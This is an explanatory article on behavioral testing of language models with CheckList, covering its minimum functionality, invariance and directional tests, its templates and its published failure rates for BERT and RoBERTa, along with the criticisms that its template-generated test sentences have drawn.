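# Behavioral Testing of Language Models with Minimum Functionality, Invariance and Directional Tests

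## Testing a language model as a black box

Behavioral testing checks a language system without examining its internal workings. A tester writes many short inputs, each aimed at one narrow skill, and compares each output with an answer or rule fixed in advance. The method comes from software engineering. Its best-known form for language is CheckList, a procedure and software tool that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020).

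In November 2019 the group tested the sentiment analysis services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon on sentences that deny something bad, such as "The food is not poor." Most people would read that sentence as mild praise, or at worst as a neutral remark. All three services labeled some of the sentences negative, and Google's mislabeled more than half of them this way.

A sentiment service is a text classifier, a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a short fixed list. Here the labels are positive, neutral and negative, and the service usually returns a probability for each. Companies sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text over the internet and get the label back. The customer never sees the code or the training data. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns from a very large body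 of text to predict what comes next. It answers in free text, but a user can use it as a classifier by asking it to reply with one of the three labels. The first models tested with CheckList also included two older and smaller language models, Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa. Researchers fine-tune these models, which means training them further on labeled examples of one task after they have learned from general text.

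### What held-out accuracy hides

Developers usually grade a classifier by its held-out accuracy. They collect labeled examples, set some aside, train the model on the rest, and report the share of the set-aside examples that it labels correctly. This gives a fair estimate of average performance on text from the same source as the examples.

The training and held-out portions come from the same source, so they share its quirks. If a cue happens to go with a certain label in the training portion, it will do so in the held-out portion too, and a model that relies on the cue will score well. In the slides for their conference talk, Ribeiro and colleagues borrow an example from a 2016 analysis of systems that answer questions about pictures. When asked what the moustache in a picture is made of, the system correctly answers "banana". It also answers "banana" when asked about the eyes, and when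 the whole question is "What?". If a held-out set contained only the moustache question, the system's answer would count as a success.

Most benchmarks come from collections of ordinary text, as Belinkov and Glass (2018) point out in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, so each construction appears about as often as people use it. A model can therefore get a rare construction wrong every time with little effect on its score. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) note in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* that a large and varied test set may measure typical performance well but fail to account for the worst cases. A single percentage also doesn't show the developer where the errors are.

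Negation is CheckList's clearest example. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa sentiment models trained on SST-2, a collection of movie-review sentences. The models scored 92.7% and 94.8% on SST-2, and 91.5% and 93.9% on the roughly 18% of validation sentences that contain a negation, so a developer who checked negation separately would have seen nothing wrong. But on simple test sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. When a neutral aside separated the negation from the word it applied to, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", the failure rates were 74.0% and 30.2%. The example is therefore much stronger for BERT than for RoBERTa.

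A model can be right on nine in ten natural negations and wrong on most of these test sentences, probably because a real review sentence containing "not" tends to have other words that reveal the verdict. The model can then get the label right without working out what the "not" applies to. The test sentences lack those other words. They are also about airlines, in a clipped style that film critics don't use, and the CheckList slides concede that some failures are unsurprising for this reason. The slides blame the datasets, which they say do not reflect the conditions people care about. That argument is convincing for a service sold for use on social media posts, but less so for a research model trained only on film reviews.

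### Ideas from software engineering

In software engineering, a "black-box" test uses only a program's inputs and outputs, with no knowledge of its internal structure. Ribeiro and colleagues use "behavioral testing" as another name for this, citing Boris Beizer's 1995 textbook on the subject. Testers can run the same tests on any language model, even one whose owner discloses nothing about it, and a buyer can compare two products directly. The drawback is that a failed test doesn't show why the model failed.

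Researchers with access to a model's internals can also use probing, which means training a small classifier on the model's internal activations to see whether they contain some piece of information. In work cited by the CheckList paper, probes on BERT identified named entities (people, places, organizations) with 96.7% accuracy. But a BERT model fine-tuned to spot duplicate questions was wrong on 35.1% of pairs in which the testers had changed a person's name in only one of the two questions. A model can therefore contain information that has too little effect on its answers, which are all the user sees.

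The simplest black-box check is the unit test, which runs a small piece of code on an input whose correct output the programmer knows. *Behavioral Testing of NLP models* (2020), a blog post introducing CheckList, gives this one:

`assert add(1, 2) == 3`

The line raises an error if the function returns anything except 3. The post then adds lines for zero, opposite numbers and two negative numbers, each testing a kind of addition that might go wrong. A sentence with a known label can test a classifier in the same way. The analogy is imperfect because engineers write unit tests for components, and a neural network has no negation component that anyone could run on its own. CheckList therefore tests a skill through the whole system's performance of a task.

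Unit tests need known answers, and for many programs nobody has them. Testers call this the oracle problem, an oracle being any means of deciding whether an output is correct. Metamorphic testing, which Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, trace to a 1998 technical report by T. Y. Chen and others, gets around it by checking how two outputs relate. The standard example is a program that computes sines:

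`sin(x) = sin(180° − x)`

*Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a program that computes sines. It returns 0.8415 for an angle of 57.3°, which may or may not be right. The tester then runs it on 180° − 57.3°, or 122.7°, and gets 0.8402. The two values should be equal, so the program has a fault, and the tester has found it without knowing the sine of either angle. The same paper reports an experiment on a faulty sine program that gave correct results for all five angles whose sines every textbook lists, so checking it against those known answers missed the fault. When the experimenters tested the same angles with ten relations of this sort, the program violated at least two relations for every angle, and seven for 90°. This is a reason to use metamorphic tests even where an oracle exists, and *PSALM* (2025) notes that testers can do so.

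The relation doesn't have to be an equality. Segura and colleagues describe a search engine test in which adding a word to a query should never increase the number of results. A search for "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, so the engine passed. Passing proves little by itself, because a correct program must satisfy the relation but an incorrect one may too. For example, a program that returned 0 for every angle would pass the sine test above.

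No formula gives the right sentiment score for a tweet to an airline, and paying people to label tweets is slow. But if a passenger thanks American Airlines for a different flight to Chicago, replacing "Chicago" with "Dallas" shouldn't change the score. This replacement did change the output of commercial services, according to UC Irvine's *Sameer Singh Wins Best Paper Award at ACL 2020* (2020), a news item about one of CheckList's authors.

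### From challenge sets to CheckList

Developers of language software wrote test sentences by hand long before neural networks became the standard approach. *Framework and Resources for Natural Language Parser Evaluation* (2007) names a 1987 Hewlett-Packard suite and *TSNLP* (Test Suites for Natural Language Processing, 1996) among the best known. *TSNLP* was designed to test parsers and grammar checkers in English, French and German. Its writers usually built each item around a single grammatical phenomenon, or a planned combination, to keep other phenomena from affecting the result. They also deliberately included ungrammatical items, and testers reported results on those separately.

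Belinkov and Glass describe a gap of a couple of decades before such collections, by then usually called challenge sets, became popular again. One of the early revivals was in machine translation. For *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (2017), Isabelle, Cherry and Foster wrote sentences around known difficulties in translating English into French, such as the verb "to know", which becomes *savoir* or *connaître* depending on the grammar of what follows. Three colleagues then rated the output of four systems by hand. This work doesn't carry over well to the opposite direction, where the difficulties are different, so *A Challenge Set for French --> English Machine Translation* (2018) had to start afresh. Its stated purpose was to supplement average scores with a more detailed picture of what still goes wrong.

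CheckList has the same purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues accept two criticisms of challenge sets, that they are small and that they don't resemble real text. They address the first with sentence templates that generate hundreds of test cases, and the second by editing real, unlabeled text. Many challenge sets collect hard cases, but much of CheckList consists of sentences that any system with the skill being tested should find easy.

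The method's center is a grid. Its rows are capabilities, broad skills that most language tasks call on, and its columns are three types of test: minimum functionality tests, which resemble unit tests, and invariance and directional expectation tests, which are metamorphic. The tester goes from cell to cell, writes one or more tests where the combination makes sense, and records a failure rate for each. Some cells stay empty. In the paper's opening illustration, negation has only a minimum functionality test. The authors suggest ten capabilities to start with:

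| Capability | What it concerns | Example from CheckList |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and parts of speech | Words that matter for the task | "This was a good flight." is positive |
| Taxonomy | Synonyms, antonyms, categories | Becoming "more vocal" and "more outspoken" are the same question |
| Robustness | Typos and irrelevant changes | "thanks" becomes "thakns"; same sentiment |
| Named entities | People, places, organizations | "Cuba" becomes "Canada"; same sentiment |
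| Fairness | Treatment of social groups | "I am a black woman." is neutral |
| Temporal | Order of events | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." is positive |
| Negation | What a "not" does to a statement | "The food is not poor." is positive or neutral |
| Coreference | Whom a pronoun refers to | "Victoria and Alex are friends. Her mom is an agent": Victoria's mom |
| Semantic role labeling | Who does what to whom | "Richard bothers Elizabeth": Elizabeth is the one bothered |
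| Logic | Symmetry and consistency | Swapping the two questions in a pair leaves the answer unchanged |

The same rows can be used for different tasks, but the expectations must be set for each task. Changing a place name should not change a tweet's sentiment, but changing it in only one of two duplicate questions should mean they are no longer duplicates.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the grid's list of capabilities helps by giving 18 people with some background in language processing two hours to test BERT on duplicate questions. Six worked without guidance, covering 3.2 capabilities on average and finding 2.2 bugs that they rated as worth fixing. Another six had the list, and they covered 7.5 capabilities and found 5.5 such bugs. The last six had both the list and the template tools, and they covered 7.8 capabilities and found 6.2 bugs. Most of the gain came with the list, while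 the tools mainly raised the number of cases per test, from 5 to 198. The groups were small, and participants judged the severity of their own findings, although a rater who had written none of the tests gave nearly identical totals. Users can also add to the list. The team behind Microsoft's sentiment service proposed capabilities of its own, such as handling texts of different lengths, when it tried CheckList for about five hours.

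### Capability, functionality, test case, suite

A collection of tests has several layers, which Luz de Araujo and Roth describe using the scheme of HateCheck, a 2021 suite for hate speech detectors. The test sentence "The food is not poor." can illustrate all of them. The capability it tests is negation (HateCheck calls a capability a "functionality class"). A functionality is one specific behavior within a capability, in this case that a negated negative statement is positive or neutral. "This aircraft is not private." tests another functionality of negation, that a negated neutral statement stays neutral.

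A test case is the sentence together with its expectation. Luz de Araujo and Roth write it as a pair (*X*, *b*), where *X* is a list of inputs and *b* is a function that takes the model's outputs for all of *X* and returns 1 if they are as expected and 0 otherwise. In this example, *X* holds one sentence, and *b* returns 1 if the label is positive or neutral. For the airline tweet, *X* holds both the Chicago and the Dallas versions and *b* compares their labels, so the two tweets are one test case.

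The test suite is the whole collection of cases, grouped by functionality. The pass rate of a functionality is the share of its cases for which *b* returns 1. CheckList instead uses "test" to mean a functionality with all its cases, typically 500 in the sentiment suite. Ribeiro and colleagues published their suites along with the stored predictions of the models they tested, so anyone can rerun the scoring or add another model to the comparison.

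A test suite's coverage is how much of the behavior that matters it exercises, and this depends on which functionalities its writers thought to test. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that CheckList's sentiment suite checks that the label stays the same when a person's name changes, but has no such check for organization names.

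## The three kinds of test: minimum functionality, invariance and directional

Luz de Araujo and Roth represent a test case as a pair (*X*, *b*), where *X* is a list of inputs and *b* is a function that returns pass or fail. This representation fits all three of CheckList's test types. For each input, the model returns a prediction ŷ, a list of probabilities with one entry per label. The types differ in how many inputs *X* holds and in the rule inside *b*.

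The three kinds of test also require different inputs from the tester. In CheckList, the software that Ribeiro and colleagues released, a minimum functionality test takes texts and a correct label. An invariance test takes texts and their edited versions, with no label. A directional test takes the same inputs as an invariance test and a function that defines which changes in the output are acceptable. The scheme is still in use, and *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's edits to large language models.

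### Minimum functionality tests

Here *X* holds one input, and the tester knows its correct label *y*:

`b = 1 if argmax ŷ = y, otherwise 0`

"Argmax" means the label with the highest probability. Suppose a model gives "This was a good flight." the probabilities 0.08 for negative, 0.21 for neutral and 0.71 for positive. The top label is positive, so the case passes. It would also pass at 0.29, 0.30 and 0.41, since only the top label matters. A tester who wants to require more confidence can write a stricter rule, and CheckList's documentation includes one that requires a top probability above 0.95.

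For some test cases, such as "The food is not poor.", either a positive or a neutral label is correct. The BERT and RoBERTa sentiment models have only positive and negative labels, so Ribeiro and colleagues count a positive probability between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral, a convention the models were not trained on. A model that gives the sentence a positive probability of 0.40 therefore passes, but it would fail if the test used only its top label, which is negative.

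A minimum functionality test is a text with a label, like an ordinary held-out example, but the text is chosen to depend on a single behavior and offer few other clues to the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore recommend these tests for catching models that rely on shortcuts. In the sentiment suite, Luz de Araujo and Roth count about 68,000 minimum functionality cases, 9,000 directional cases and 8,000 invariance cases.

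### Invariance tests

In an invariance test, *X* holds an original input and one or more edited versions that should have the same label. With ŷ₀ for the original's prediction and ŷᵢ for that of the *i*-th edited version, the rule is:

`b = 1 if argmax ŷ₀ = argmax ŷᵢ for every i, otherwise 0`

Suppose a two-label model gives a positive probability of 0.81 to the tweet thanking an airline for a different flight to Chicago. The probability is 0.77 when the city is changed to Dallas and 0.46 when it is changed to Denver. The whole case fails because the Denver edit changes the label to negative. A case with more edits therefore has more chances to fail. If each edit had an independent 5% chance of changing the label, a case with one edit would fail 5% of the time and a case with ten edits about 40% of the time. This makes two failure rates hard to compare unless their cases have similar numbers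 of edits.

An invariance test checks whether an edit changes the output, without using the correct label. If the edit preserves the label, a change shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one. Because an edit can turn a wrong answer into a right one, *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019), which tests image classifiers, separates the rate at which outputs change from the rate at which they are wrong.

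This kind of fault may not show up in accuracy at all. *The ICL Consistency Test* (2023) describes a model that gets the same accuracy with two equivalent instructions but is right about different sentences under each. Suppose it labels 80 of 100 sentences correctly under each instruction, and none of the errors overlap. Rewording the instruction then changes whether the label is correct for 40 sentences, but accuracy stays at 80%.

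### How large a change counts as a failure

CheckList's published failure rates use a looser rule than the formula above. An invariance case fails only if the label changes and the probability also moves by more than 0.1. For a plain two-label model, where anything above 0.5 is positive, the two rules compare as follows:

| Positive probability, before and after the edit | Label changes | Strict rule | CheckList's rule |
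|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 → 0.47 | Yes | Fail | Pass |
| 0.55 → 0.44 | Yes | Fail | Fail |
| 0.95 → 0.60 | No | Pass | Pass |

The tolerance keeps near-ties out of the results. At a probability of 0.55, almost any edit could change the label, so a developer learns little from a long list of such cases. But a customer who sees only the label still sees it change from positive to negative. The last row has the largest shift in probability but passes under both rules, because both count a failure only when the label changes.

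The neutral band changes these results again. For CheckList's BERT and RoBERTa sentiment models, 0.55 and 0.47 are both neutral, so the case passes even under the strict rule. The label now changes at 1/3 and 2/3. A drop from 0.70 to 0.64 changes it from positive to neutral, which fails the strict rule but passes CheckList's.

When a chatbot returns only a label, the tester has no probability to set a tolerance on, and the label may change even when the input doesn't. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures how often a model's judgment of an answer agrees with what the model itself generated. To check that measure, the researchers reran 200 items five times each with identical prompts and settings. Average stability was 0.825 for Mistral Large, 0.900 for GPT-5, 0.947 for GPT-5.2 and 0.960 for Claude Opus 4.5, each on 14 to 19 items. These are small samples from a different task,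 but they point to a necessary control, which is to run the unedited inputs twice and compare the labels. If a model changes its label on 5% of exact repeats, a 6% failure rate after typos is weak evidence that the typos had any effect.

### Directional expectation tests

A directional test has the same list of inputs, but its edits should matter. A comparison function δ takes two predictions, one for the original and one for an edited version, and returns 1 if the change between them is acceptable. Every edited version has to satisfy it:

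`b = 1 if δ(ŷ₀, ŷᵢ) = 1 for every i, otherwise 0`

Luz de Araujo and Roth write δ in four ways for the sentiment suite. In the table, *c*\* is the label, positive or negative, with the highest probability for the original text.

| Expectation | Example of an edit | δ = 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Not more negative | Add "You are extraordinary." | ŷᵢ[negative] ≤ ŷ₀[negative] |
| Not more positive | Add "You are lame." | ŷᵢ[positive] ≤ ŷ₀[positive] |
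| Not more confident | Add "somewhat" | ŷᵢ[*c*\*] ≤ ŷ₀[*c*\*] |
| Not less confident | Add "really" | ŷᵢ[*c*\*] ≥ ŷ₀[*c*\*] |

Suppose a model gives "The crew was helpful." a 0.70 probability of being positive, and the tester adds "You are lame." The case passes if the probability falls to 0.40 and fails if it rises to 0.85. A rise to 0.75 fails under the formula but passes in CheckList, which allows a movement of up to 0.1 in the wrong direction here too. Failure rates under the formula and in CheckList are therefore not directly comparable.

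If the probability stays at exactly 0.70, the case passes under both. All four versions of δ only rule out movement in the wrong direction, so a model that ignored the insult would pass.

The confidence versions work for either sentiment. If a model gives "The seat was bad." a 0.80 probability of being negative, changing it to "The seat was somewhat bad." should not raise that probability. Another edit in the suite puts "I used to think" in front of an opinion, which also should not raise the model's confidence in its original label.

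These tests are much less informative when a model is nearly certain about everything. Luz de Araujo and Roth trained a BERT model on movie reviews in the ordinary way and ran it on the sentiment suite, where its average confidence was 0.97. Confidence can rise by at most 0.03 from that average, so a "not more confident" test has almost no room to fail. With CheckList's tolerance of 0.1, the test cannot fail on any text where the model's initial confidence is above 0.9.

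The same problem affects tests that add a phrase. If a tweet already has a positive probability of 0.97, adding an insult can't raise it by more than 0.1, so only tweets that start lower can reveal a fault. CheckList's own BERT model failed 0.0% of the cases with an added negative phrase and 0.2% of those with an added positive one, while RoBERTa failed 13.2% and 10.2%. These rates don't show whether BERT handled the added phrases better or fewer of its cases had room to fail.

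High confidence causes the opposite problem for "not less confident" tests. Under the strict formula, a fall from 0.99 to 0.98 after adding "really" counts as a failure, though few people would call it a bug. A tolerance removes these trivial failures but doesn't fix the tests that can't fail.

Luz de Araujo and Roth also object to what the confidence versions are meant to measure. A classifier's probability reflects its confidence in the label, not the strength of the sentiment. "The soup was quite nice." is mild but clear praise, so a good classifier could give the positive label a probability of 0.99. "Oh brilliant, another delay" expresses strong annoyance, but a classifier might reasonably give the negative label a lower probability because of the sarcasm. Adding "very" to a sentence should strengthen the sentiment, but it need not make the label more certain. Luz de Araujo and Roth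 suggest keeping tests of intensity for systems that return a numeric or finely graded sentiment score. That seems right, and it means that when a two-label classifier fails a test using "somewhat" or "really", the failure is poor evidence of a language error.

### Why a constant answer passes

A sentiment program could ignore its input and always return 0.9 for positive and 0.1 for negative, just as the sine program returns 0 for every angle. It would pass every invariance test because its label never changes. It would also pass every directional test in the table above, because its probabilities never change and all four versions of δ allow equality.

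A program that always predicts a positive label fails any minimum functionality test case whose correct label is negative. It passes the "Simple positives" example in CheckList's documentation, which fills "This is a ..." with words such as "good" and "excellent", because the correct label is always positive. A suite therefore needs a matching set of simple negatives.

Real models sometimes behave this way. *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021) reports that ELECTRA-small, a small language model, was 100% consistent because it labeled every sentence pair "equivalent". It had been trained on MRPC, a collection of sentence pairs that either do or don't mean the same thing. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that training on the tests themselves can produce the same behavior when the minimum functionality tests are left out.

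A milder form appears in large language models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' accuracy with how consistently they answered paraphrased questions. Among larger models the two rose together, with a correlation of 0.79. But high invariance is a good sign only in a model that is also often right, since some of the least accurate models were also highly consistent, possibly because they repeated the same wrong answer whatever the wording.

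One remedy is to require the answers to be correct as well. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, study contrast sets, which are bundles of nearly identical examples that depend on the same knowledge. A bundle counts as consistent only if the model gets every example in it right, so a model that always gives the same answer fails any bundle whose labels differ. This method requires someone to label every example.

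This measure also depends on accuracy. A model that gets 16 of 20 answers right across ten bundles of two examples has a consistency of 60% if its four errors fall in four different bundles, and 80% if they fall in two. Johnson and Marasović therefore propose judging a model's consistency against what is possible for an equally accurate model, which in this case is at most 80%.

### The duplicate-question tests

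CheckList's tests for duplicate questions show how the three types work together. The task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning them on labeled pairs. The models scored 91.1% and 91.3% on the standard benchmark, above human accuracy. These are 2019 models, so the failure rates below describe systems of that time.

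| Test | Type | Expected output | BERT failures | RoBERTa failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the two questions | INV | Same answer | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| Change a name in both questions | INV | Same answer | 11.8% | 9.4% |
| Change a name in one question | DIR | Not duplicates | 35.1% | 30.1% |
| Make one question a paraphrase of the other | DIR | Duplicates | 69.0% | 25.0% |
| Logical implication across three questions | DIR | Consistent answers | 9.7% | 8.5% |
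| "before" against "after" | MFT | Not duplicates | 98.0% | 34.4% |
| Active to passive, same meaning | MFT | Duplicates | 65.8% | 98.6% |
| Active to passive, different meaning | MFT | Not duplicates | 97.4% | 100.0% |

Most of the directional tests here expect a particular label, unlike those for sentiment. If a name is changed in only one question, the right answer is "not duplicates", whatever the model predicted for the original pair. In effect, this is a minimum functionality test built from real text. A model that always answered "duplicates" would pass both invariance tests but fail every case of this one, while a model that always answered "not duplicates" would pass this test but fail the paraphrase test.

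The symmetry test only swaps the two questions, so a correct system would never fail it. The failure rates of 4.4% and 2.2% are low compared with the rest of the table, but they concern a basic requirement of the task, and CheckList doesn't count a change of label as a failure if the probability moved by 0.1 or less. *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* included a similar reversal and found that most models were inconsistent, while five human annotators were highly consistent even though they were less accurate than the models on several tasks.

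The implication test derives the expected answer from the model's other answers. If the model labels questions A and B as duplicates, and A and C as duplicates, it should also label B and C as duplicates. The test can find a contradiction without anyone knowing which of the three answers is wrong.

The rule applies only when the model has called both of the first two pairs duplicates, so the failure rate depends on how the other cases are counted. CheckList's code lets an expectation function return "None" when the test doesn't apply, which leaves the case out of the count. Suppose the rule applies to 200 of 1,000 triples and the model breaks it in 20. The failure rate is 10% if the other 800 are left out, but 2% if they count as passes. A model that gives every pair the same answer never breaks the rule.

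The minimum functionality tests give much worse results. BERT failed 98.0% of pairs like "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?", calling nearly all of them duplicates. RoBERTa failed 34.4%. On pairs that asked about someone's life before and after becoming, say, an agent, BERT failed every case and RoBERTa failed none. RoBERTa evidently distinguished "before" from "after" more reliably in one kind of sentence than in the other, so neither rate is a fair measure of whether it can distinguish them in general.

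RoBERTa got nearly every active-passive pair wrong. "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" are the same question, but RoBERTa classified 98.6% of such pairs as different. "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" are different questions, and it classified all such pairs as duplicates. A constant answer can't explain this, since RoBERTa gave opposite answers to the two sets, but the order of the names might. The names change places in the Anna and Benjamin pair but not in the Danielle and Alyssa pair. A model that treated the same names in the same order as a sign of duplicates would produce almost exactly these results.

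Two more tests fit that explanation, one of them only after its labels are corrected. RoBERTa failed every case with a symmetric relation, such as "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?", which mean the same thing. The paper also reports a 100% failure rate on asymmetric relations, such as "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?", which are different questions. That would mean RoBERTa called them duplicates. But Luz de Araujo and Roth found that the released cases for this test were labelled "duplicate", apparently by mistake, and changed the label. If the published rate came from the same labels, RoBERTa had correctly answered "not duplicate" every time.

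## Writing test cases with templates, word lists and edits

A tester can begin with any cell of CheckList's grid, for example a minimum functionality test of negation. The first step is to write one sentence that depends on the skill, such as "I didn't love the food.", and to decide on its correct label, here negative. The tester then looks for words that could change without affecting the label. Ribeiro and colleagues turned this sentence into a template, a sentence with slots:

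`I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.`

Each slot has a word list. Suppose the negations are "didn't" and "can't say I", the positive verbs are "love" and "like", and the things are "food", "flight" and "service". The software builds every combination, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food." to "I can't say I like the service." Three lists of ten entries would give 1,000. The tester writes the expected label only once, because "negative" is correct for every sentence.

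Testing many combinations helps because a model may handle "didn't" correctly but get "can't say I" wrong, and a handful of sentences could easily miss that error. But the combinations are less varied than their number suggests, since they all share one sentence pattern.

The single label also means that one bad entry in a list can make the label unreliable for many sentences. If "miss" gets into a list of ten positive verbs, a tenth of the sentences will be like "I didn't miss the food", which isn't clearly a complaint. A model that classifies them sensibly could then fail the test.

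Templates can be more elaborate than this. *AutoTestForge* (2025), which describes a system for automating such tests, gives one with an aside in the middle:

`{neg}, given {neutral}, that {i} {pos_verb_present} {the} {air_noun}.`

One way to fill the template is "I don't think, given it's a Tuesday, that I like this airline." *AutoTestForge* objects that the usual approach is inefficient because each case tests only one capability. This is deliberate in a minimum functionality test, because a wrong answer then points to a failure in one skill.

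### Finding words for the slots

CheckList comes with lists of names, cities, countries, nationalities, religions and terms for sexual orientation. Ribeiro and colleagues took the names and places from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and warn that this favors names found on Wikipedia. The lists group names and cities by country, so a tester can pair French names with French cities. The software chooses between "a" and "an" to suit the next word.

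For other slots, the tester can get suggestions from a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it. CheckList uses RoBERTa for this in English. Given "I really {mask} the flight.", RoBERTa's suggestions include "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". All four are grammatical, but "regret" is negative and the others are positive, so a person sorts the suggestions into lists of positive, negative and neutral verbs. The tester can then reuse those lists in other templates.

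Some slots need no sorting. In "This is a good {mask}.", the suggestions include "idea", "sign" and "thing", and the sentence stays positive with any of them. Replacing a word that carries the sentiment is riskier. In the software's documentation, the top five replacements for "good" in "This is a good movie." are "great", "horror", "bad", "terrible" and "cult", and only "great" keeps the meaning. A tester who wants synonyms can combine the suggestions with WordNet, a database of relations between words, and keep only the words that both sources support.

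### Editing real text

The other way to write test cases is to edit existing text, such as the unlabeled airline tweets in CheckList's sentiment tests. An edit function takes a text and returns one or more changed versions, or nothing if the edit doesn't apply. The documentation's example replaces "John" with "Luke" and "Mark". Given "John is a man", "Mary is a woman" and "John is an apostle", the function skips the second sentence and returns two test cases, each with an original and two edited versions.

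CheckList has ready-made functions for common edits. One makes typos by swapping neighboring letters, and others change names, locations or numbers, expand or form contractions such as "isn't", or insert a negation. For the tweets, Ribeiro and colleagues also added randomly generated links and Twitter handles. Testers can also write their own functions, such as one that adds "Having said this, I hated it" to the end of a review.

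Testers mainly use edits for invariance and directional tests and templates for minimum functionality tests. A good edit function is harder to write than a template, according to Ribeiro and colleagues, but it produces many cases at once. Templates are better for a construction that is rare in the available text or usually appears alongside other clues to the answer.

### The two user studies

Ribeiro and colleagues first tried the method with the team responsible for Microsoft's sentiment service. The team already used public benchmarks and its own test collections, including one for negation, and had fixed many bugs that it or its customers had found. In a session of about five hours, the researchers explained CheckList without showing their own tests, then helped with the programming. The team devised about 30 tests, half of them minimum functionality tests and the rest split roughly evenly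 between invariance and directional tests.

There was time to implement about 20 of the tests. Some covered behavior the researchers hadn't thought of, such as hashtags written as one word ("#IHateYou") and implied negation ("I wish it was good"). The team found many bugs it hadn't known about and said it would add CheckList to its development process. This is encouraging, but the paper doesn't report how many there were, and no second team spent five hours testing the service another way for comparison. Ribeiro also worked at Microsoft, in its research division.

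The second study, in which three groups of six spent two hours testing BERT on duplicate questions, did have a comparison group. Eight participants came from industry and ten from universities, and only one had worked on this task before. Everyone could look at the validation data, and everyone wrote only minimum functionality tests. The table gives averages per person:

| | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and template tools |
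|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Total severity of bugs | 10.8 | 21.7 | 23.7 |
| Serious bugs | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Participants rated each bug from 1 ("not a bug") to 5 (no model with this bug should be in production), and the last row shows how many bugs were rated 3 or higher.

Ribeiro and colleagues write that people without the template tools often missed bugs because their cases weren't varied enough, even when they were testing the right thing. The results support this only weakly. People with the tools produced forty times as many cases per test and found 0.7 more serious bugs each on average, but the two groups' ranges overlap (6.2 ± 0.9 with the tools and 5.5 ± 1.7 without). No group had the tools without the list, and nobody wrote edit functions, so the study can't show how much the tools or edit functions help by themselves.

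### Are the sentences too artificial?

*Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing* (2024) points out that a template limits the variety of grammar and meaning because it fixes the structure of every sentence it produces. Its sentences can also look unlike anything in a model's training data. *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing* (2024) argues that a model may then get an answer wrong because the form is unfamiliar, even though it has the knowledge.

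The choice of template can change a result completely. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *SYNTHEVAL*, used a language model to help find difficult sentences and then wrote templates based on them by hand. They tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and a large RoBERTa model, both fine-tuned for sentiment and both above 90% accuracy on SST-2, the collection of movie-review sentences. Three of their templates negate a negative word, and all three should get a positive label:

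| Template | DistilBERT failures | RoBERTa failures |
|---|---|---|
| This {NOUN} is not {NEG_ADJ}. | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| I don't think this {NOUN} is {NEG_ADJ}. | 53.1% | 29.5% |
| I can't find anything {NEG_ADJ} to say about this {NOUN}. | 94.1% | 8.5% |

A tester who had written only the first template would have concluded that both models handle this kind of negation, while one who had written only the third would have concluded that DistilBERT can hardly handle it.

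Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, found the same problem in measurements of gender bias. They took seven published sentiment templates, such as "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]," and reworded them in 40 ways that kept roughly the same meaning. For each version, they checked whether a RoBERTa model gave significantly different scores to sentences about men and sentences about women. The conclusion changed for 13 of the 40. A significant difference in favor of men disappeared in nine of these and appeared in three, and the direction of the difference reversed in the remaining one.

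Some of those changes may be small movements across the threshold for statistical significance. That explanation is less likely for another of their results, from a model that fills in a missing word. With the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE].", the model associated 21.7% of positive traits more strongly with male words than with female words. Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 66.5%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6.1%. Seshadri and colleagues recommend larger and more varied sets of templates, or handwritten test data where suitable data exist.

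The main reply to these criticisms is that simple sentences isolate a skill, which ordinary text often can't do. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) used templates to build about 350,000 pairs of English sentences for testing grammar. It notes that natural text may contain too few examples of a complex construction, and that the automatic parsers that could find more make more mistakes as sentences get more complex. Its templates kept living and non-living subjects separate so that the sentences stayed reasonably plausible.

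This is a good defense of individual failures. People easily understand "I can't find anything awful to say about this book", so a model that labels it negative has a fault, however rare the sentence is. The defense is weaker for the failure rate, which depends heavily on the templates the tester happened to write.

Ribeiro and colleagues also answer that invariance and directional tests can use real text. But an edit can spoil a natural sentence or make the expected result wrong. In *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications* (2023), Ji, Feng and colleagues ran CheckList's automatic edits on movie-review sentences and had graduate students of English judge a sample of the reported bugs. The students confirmed only 68.2% of the sampled bugs for one model and 64.7% for the other. For duplicate questions, the figures were 88.7% and 95.8%.

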